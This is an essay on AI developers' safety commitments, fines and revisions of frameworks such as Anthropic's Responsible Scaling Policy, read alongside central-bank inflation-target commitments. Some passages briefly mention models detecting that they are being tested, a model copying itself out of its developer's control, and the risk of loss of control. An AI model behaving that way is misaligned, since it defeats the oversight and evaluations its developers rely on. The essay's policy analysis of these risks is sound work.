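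New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can have broken either yet. The New York law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

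Audits would make numbers more useful, because an auditor could check whether a developer met a limit like xAI's 1 in 20 but would struggle to check whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

The European Union's code of practice works less directly. Companies that choose to sign it write a framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit to applying them. The binding duties come from the EU's AI Act, and the code describes one way to fulfil them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that missed its own number would not automatically be fined. No fine was publicly known by December 2026, only four months after the Commission gained this power.

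The penalties differ greatly. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 18 hours' revenue. If releasing a model early earns the developer $20 million, it still gains $19 million after the fine, even if it is certain to be caught. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $150 million.

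### Do fines make developers promise less?

A developer can reduce the risk of a fine by improving its models or, usually more cheaply, by loosening its promise. Suppose a company expects its models to misbehave in 30 percent of cases on some test, with a standard deviation of 5 points from one model to the next. Each point it adds to its published limit costs $100,000 in lost business. If exceeding the limit costs $10 million, the cheapest limit is about 40 percent. If exceeding it costs $100 million, the cheapest limit is about 45 percent.

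In this example the heavier fine makes a breach much rarer, but only because the company promises less. A real company could also spend money to make its models behave better, and a heavier fine would give it more reason to do that too. Which effect is larger depends on whether improving the model costs less than the business lost by publishing a weak limit. When customers give these limits little attention, as most New Zealand managers did the inflation target, a company loses almost no business by publishing a weak one.

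The developers' record is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. xAI dropped both of its numerical limits six months after SB 53 came into force. But it had kept both in the framework it adopted the day before the law took effect, and problems with the honesty test gave it another reason to drop one.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, because a company that can be fined for breaking a commitment has good reason to keep the enforceable document short, even if it intends to do more.

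A legislature could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to publish results on a common test, run by someone they don't control, regardless of what they have promised. Developers could still train their models for the test, and a model might detect that it was being tested, but outsiders would at least have a series of figures for every developer.

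## Exceptions and revisions

A developer that loosens its limit may be trying to avoid a fine, or it may have learned that the limit was wrong. The same doubt arises whenever a central bank sets aside or changes its target. As King's objection to fixed rules suggests, a target with no exceptions is hard to believe, but a target doesn't commit a bank to anything if the bank can drop it whenever it likes.

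### An exception with a price

In Susanne Lohmann's model in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it can overrule the banker at a fixed cost. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the cost, so the banker sets policy freely and inflation stays low. After a large shock, the government would overrule a banker who ignored unemployment, so the banker gives way just enough to prevent it. Policy therefore responds to emergencies even though the government never uses its power. Lohmann finds that the best cost of overruling is above zero but not prohibitive.

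In a simpler version that fits the worked example, the bank itself can break a rule of zero inflation but incurs a fixed penalty if it does. Suppose that in one year out of ten a slump lowers output by 8, in another a boom raises it by 8, and in the other eight there is no shock.

| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a slump | Inflation in a boom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
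| No promise | 2 | 4.67 | −0.67 | 8.13 |
| Zero inflation, no exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.20 |
| Zero inflation, except in slumps | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 6.79 |

The losses exclude the bank's penalty for using the exception. Even without that penalty, the exception leaves output 0.41 percent below normal in ordinary years, because people know that a slump may come and so expect 0.41 percent inflation on average.

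Using the exception gains the bank about 1.6 in an ordinary year and 12.8 in a slump, so a penalty of 2 limits its use to slumps as long as people don't expect the bank to use it in ordinary years too. If they do, they will expect about 2.1 percent inflation, and using the exception in an ordinary year will gain the bank 3.1. That is more than the penalty, so the bank will use it as they expected. Maurice Obstfeld showed in 1997 that escape clauses in exchange-rate commitments can bring on crises in much the same way. To prevent this, the penalty in this example has to be above 3.1, and it has to be below 12 if the bank is to use the exception in slumps at all.

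### Changing the number in advance

Clayton and Schaab let the central bank change next period's target but not the current one. In the worked example without shocks, a bank that could raise its target after workers had signed their contracts would move it from zero to 1.33 percent and cut its loss from 4 to 2.67. If it had to announce the same change before they signed, workers would expect 1.33 percent inflation, output would stay at its normal level, and the loss would rise to 4.89. The bank would therefore leave the target at zero unless the economy had changed enough to justify higher inflation.

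When the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance falls permanently, a central bank has less room to cut rates in a recession. Clayton and Schaab find that this justifies a higher inflation target and a milder penalty for exceeding it. If inflation becomes less responsive to output, the central bank is more tempted to inflate, and the target should become lower and stricter.

The right amount of notice depends on how far ahead people rely on the number. In one version of the model, almost all the promises that matter concern the next five years, and Canada reviews its target every five years. If some firms know as much about the economy as the bank does, notice is not enough, and each change also needs its own penalty.

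These models suggest two tests for an exception or a revision:

- The condition test asks whether the author stated beforehand what would justify the change.
- The timing test asks whether the author made the change before the number began to bind, meaning before it required something the author didn't want to do.

In Lohmann's model, the government needs no list of conditions, because the penalty for overruling the banker deters it from doing so over small shocks. Where the penalty for departing from the number is small, a condition written in advance has to prevent such departures. A change that carries little penalty and meets no such condition may still be wise, since nobody foresees everything, but outsiders can't tell it from giving in to temptation.

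### New Zealand and Argentina

New Zealand's listed exceptions pass the condition test, as a tax increase in October 2010 shows. The government raised its sales tax from 12.5 to 15 percent, and annual inflation passed 5 percent in mid-2011, when the target range was 1 to 3 percent. The agreement then in force listed indirect taxes as a reason for inflation to leave the range, and the Reserve Bank did not raise interest rates to offset the increase. Inflation was back below 2 percent by the end of the year. Anyone could confirm that the tax had gone up and work out how much of the inflation it explained. If sellers passed on the whole increase, taxed goods became 2.2 percent more expensive, which accounts for almost all of the overshoot.

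The wider target range did worse. In December 1996, after an election, the governor and the new government raised the ceiling from 2 to 3 percent. Underlying inflation had been above 2 percent in 1995 and 1996, so the change fails the timing test. The law allowed the two sides to renegotiate but set no criteria for raising the ceiling. The damage seems to have been small. Consumer prices rose by less than 1 percent in each of the next three years, though partly because of the Asian financial crisis. In 2002 the range became 1 to 3 percent, so its midpoint had risen from 1 percent to 1.5 and then to 2 in twelve years.

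Argentina's revision went much worse. After the new government restored honest statistics, the central bank set targets of 12 to 17 percent for 2017, 8 to 12 percent for 2018 and about 5 percent for 2019. Inflation ended 2017 near 25 percent. On December 28 the cabinet chief and two economic ministers sat beside the governor, Federico Sturzenegger, at a press conference announcing that the 2018 target would rise to 15 percent and the 5 percent goal would be put off until 2020. The bank cut its interest rate twice in January.

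The government changed the 2018 target only three days before 2018 began. By then, firms and unions had been planning for that year for months, and the old target had already been a reason to keep interest rates high. No earlier announcement had set out conditions for a change, so the revision fails both tests.

The new target was closer to what people expected, which should have made it easier to believe, like the modest promise in Barro and Gordon's model. Yet in the central bank's survey, the typical forecast for 2018 inflation rose from about 17 percent in December to more than 19 percent in January. Seeing who could change the target seems to have influenced people more than the new number did. The peso began to collapse in April, Sturzenegger resigned in June, and inflation ended the year near 48 percent. A drought and rising American interest rates contributed, so the revision doesn't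 explain all of this, but the forecasts had risen before the currency crisis.

### The Federal Reserve's average

The Federal Reserve adopted average inflation targeting in August 2020, after a long public review. Inflation had mostly been below the Fed's 2 percent target for eight years. The change passes the timing test because the Fed announced that it would tolerate higher inflation while inflation was still below the target.

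The Fed's announcement does less well on the condition test. It said that after a long period below 2 percent, the Fed would aim "moderately" above 2 percent "for some time". Jia and Wu quote Christopher Waller, one of the Fed's governors, as saying that such phrases "admittedly, are not concrete in their meaning". If inflation had averaged 1.5 percent for five years, the Fed could bring the average up to 2 percent by allowing 2.5 percent for five years or 4.5 percent for one. The announcement allowed either of these very different policies. Jia and Wu show that inflation forecasts became much more scattered after 2020, among both Fed policymakers and professional forecasters, although the pandemic would have caused some of this anyway.

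In August 2025 the Fed dropped the averaging and returned to an ordinary 2 percent target. The date was no surprise, because the Fed had said in 2020 that it would review its framework about every five years. But prices had risen by almost 4 percent a year since that announcement. To average 2 percent over ten years, the Fed would have had to keep them nearly flat for the next five. On a literal reading, it abandoned the average just as it became painful to meet. But Fed officials had meant only that they would make up for inflation that was too low, not for inflation that was too high. On that reading, the Fed broke no promise to the public. The 2020 wording is too vague to settle which reading is right, and this vagueness is a more serious fault than the decision to drop the framework.

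### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Each comes with a list of changes and the reasons for them, which is more than most developers provide. xAI dropped its two limits by adopting a new framework that omitted them. The table shows changes that loosened Anthropic's commitments or made their thresholds harder to cross.

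| Version | Date | Change | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Testing interval goes from three months to six; fixed rules on testing effort and safety margin go | Anthropic had recently finished one set of tests late |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define tests for the next safety level before it reaches the current one | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 reached a new level |
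| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Eight days before the release of Opus 4, the first model under that standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Promise to hold back unsafe models now depends on competitors | Models had "clearly approached" some thresholds |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Threshold for automated research excludes cases where overall progress is not speeding up | One week before the cut-off date for the August risk report |

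Most of these changes have a reasonable explanation. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to use 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold margin of computing power before a danger threshold. Anthropic later decided that methods for drawing out abilities go out of date and that the science wasn't good enough to justify a precise margin. It excluded insider threats from the security standard because it thought the main danger was a jailbreak that thousands of users could share, not theft by one of a few employees.

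The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before first having to meet it, when the company must have known which parts were difficult. The policy permits this, since Anthropic has to publish a new version only "prior to or on its effective date". A rule in the spirit of Clayton and Schaab would delay any loosening until the next generation of models, so that Anthropic would have to decide on it before anyone knew which requirements would be inconvenient.

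Some critics objected to what the revisions left out. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0, complains that the new version covered only theft of a model, while the original policy aimed at "containment", which also covered a model copying itself out of the company's control.

The exceptions widened too. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments and in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

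Version 3.0 made competitors' conduct part of the main commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. What it will do regardless includes publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic promises to try not to make a goal easier merely because it can't reach it. A promise to delay development remains only in an appendix, and it covers two situations that depend on competitors.

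### Arguments over the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also says that some of the old policy's later requirements may have been impossible for one company to meet. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

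Karnofsky, who argues for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had wanted such policies mainly to make companies work urgently on protections. On this view, a difficult but achievable goal serves that purpose, whereas an impossible one gives engineers nothing to work towards. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do resembles the rigid rule in the table above, which gives the worst results in the rare cases its designers didn't plan for.

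GovAI accepts part of this, since it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't follow. But it thinks the change's overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers react.

The critics have a strong reply to the argument about competition. A promise to pause is valuable only when some rivals keep going, and a race was easy to foresee in 2023. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic has taken bold stands at substantial cost, but says that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

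Version 3.0 does better than version 2.2 on the timing test. Anthropic announced openly that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. But it also wrote that its models had approached some thresholds, so it could foresee the burden of complying. The rewrite does badly on the condition test. The 2024 footnote had already stated when a rival's behaviour would justify weaker safeguards, but Anthropic replaced the rule without invoking that exception. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

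Anthropic has revised the new policy as well. Under version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI tools double the pace of research but other sources of progress shrink so much that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, which a constant pace needn't produce. This is a sensible clarification, but Anthropic made it when it was already unclear whether the company had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July 15, while METR considered it plausible that it had.

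On November 6, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors the same. Zinner quotes its filing with the US securities regulator, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. This is some evidence that the looser policy made Anthropic more candid, because admitting a crossing no longer forces it to stop. But a company selling shares risks lawsuits if it hides a problem, so Anthropic may have had to be candid anyway.

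### When rivals trigger the exception

OpenAI added a similar exception six months after Anthropic's footnote. In its April 2025 framework, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

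This clause passes the condition test better than most, because OpenAI doesn't control when a rival releases a model, and having to admit the change publicly is a small deterrent. But the last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival, still allows a large increase in risk. If a rival's model answers 20 percent of dangerous questions and OpenAI's limit is 5 percent, OpenAI could raise its limit to 19 percent and still meet the condition. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would in effect set the limit for all of them.

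Lohmann's exception works because large shocks are rare. Whether a clause about rivals works depends on how often its condition holds when the developer would like to break its promise. If a careless rival has a comparable model on the market 20 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time when a developer is tempted to release a model that has failed a test, the clause cancels the promise in four out of five cases where the promise would have made a difference. A gap of this kind is likely because rivals' releases create much of the temptation.

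Anthropic's remaining promises to delay show the same difficulty. They apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research.

| | Rivals have strong protections | Rivals' protections are weak or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Same |
| Rivals have such a model or soon will | Anthropic must delay until it matches their protections | No promise to delay |

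The empty case is probably the usual one. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The bottom left case is also hard to reach, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every such competitor. If four competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of having strong protections, the chance that all four have them is 41 percent.

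Whether the exception is justified depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the most permissive model, so once a rival has released one, a second adds little danger. That argument fails for a model that escapes its developer's control. If two companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of this, the chance that it happens at least once is almost 2 percent, so the second company nearly doubles the danger. A clause about rivals can therefore be a real escape clause for misuse, but for loss of control it mostly cancels the commitment when it would constrain the company. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's appendix makes this distinction explicitly, although OpenAI's condition about overall risk would lead to it if applied strictly.

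Anthropic has made the exception somewhat harder to use. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also say publicly how its models and protections compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are a penalty in Lohmann's sense, but they fall mainly on people who already work with the company, and the penalty is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

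Anthropic has also slowed down where no clause required it. Besides pausing general releases, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so this was a large sacrifice, and it counts against the view that Anthropic will always use the freedom it has given itself. It doesn't show that the policy bound the company, because version 3.1 had confirmed that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances but didn't require it to.

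At the same time, Amodei announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company calls the waiting period experimental, so the length will probably change. Anthropic could pass both tests by publishing what would justify a shorter wait and applying any change only to models whose training has not yet begun.
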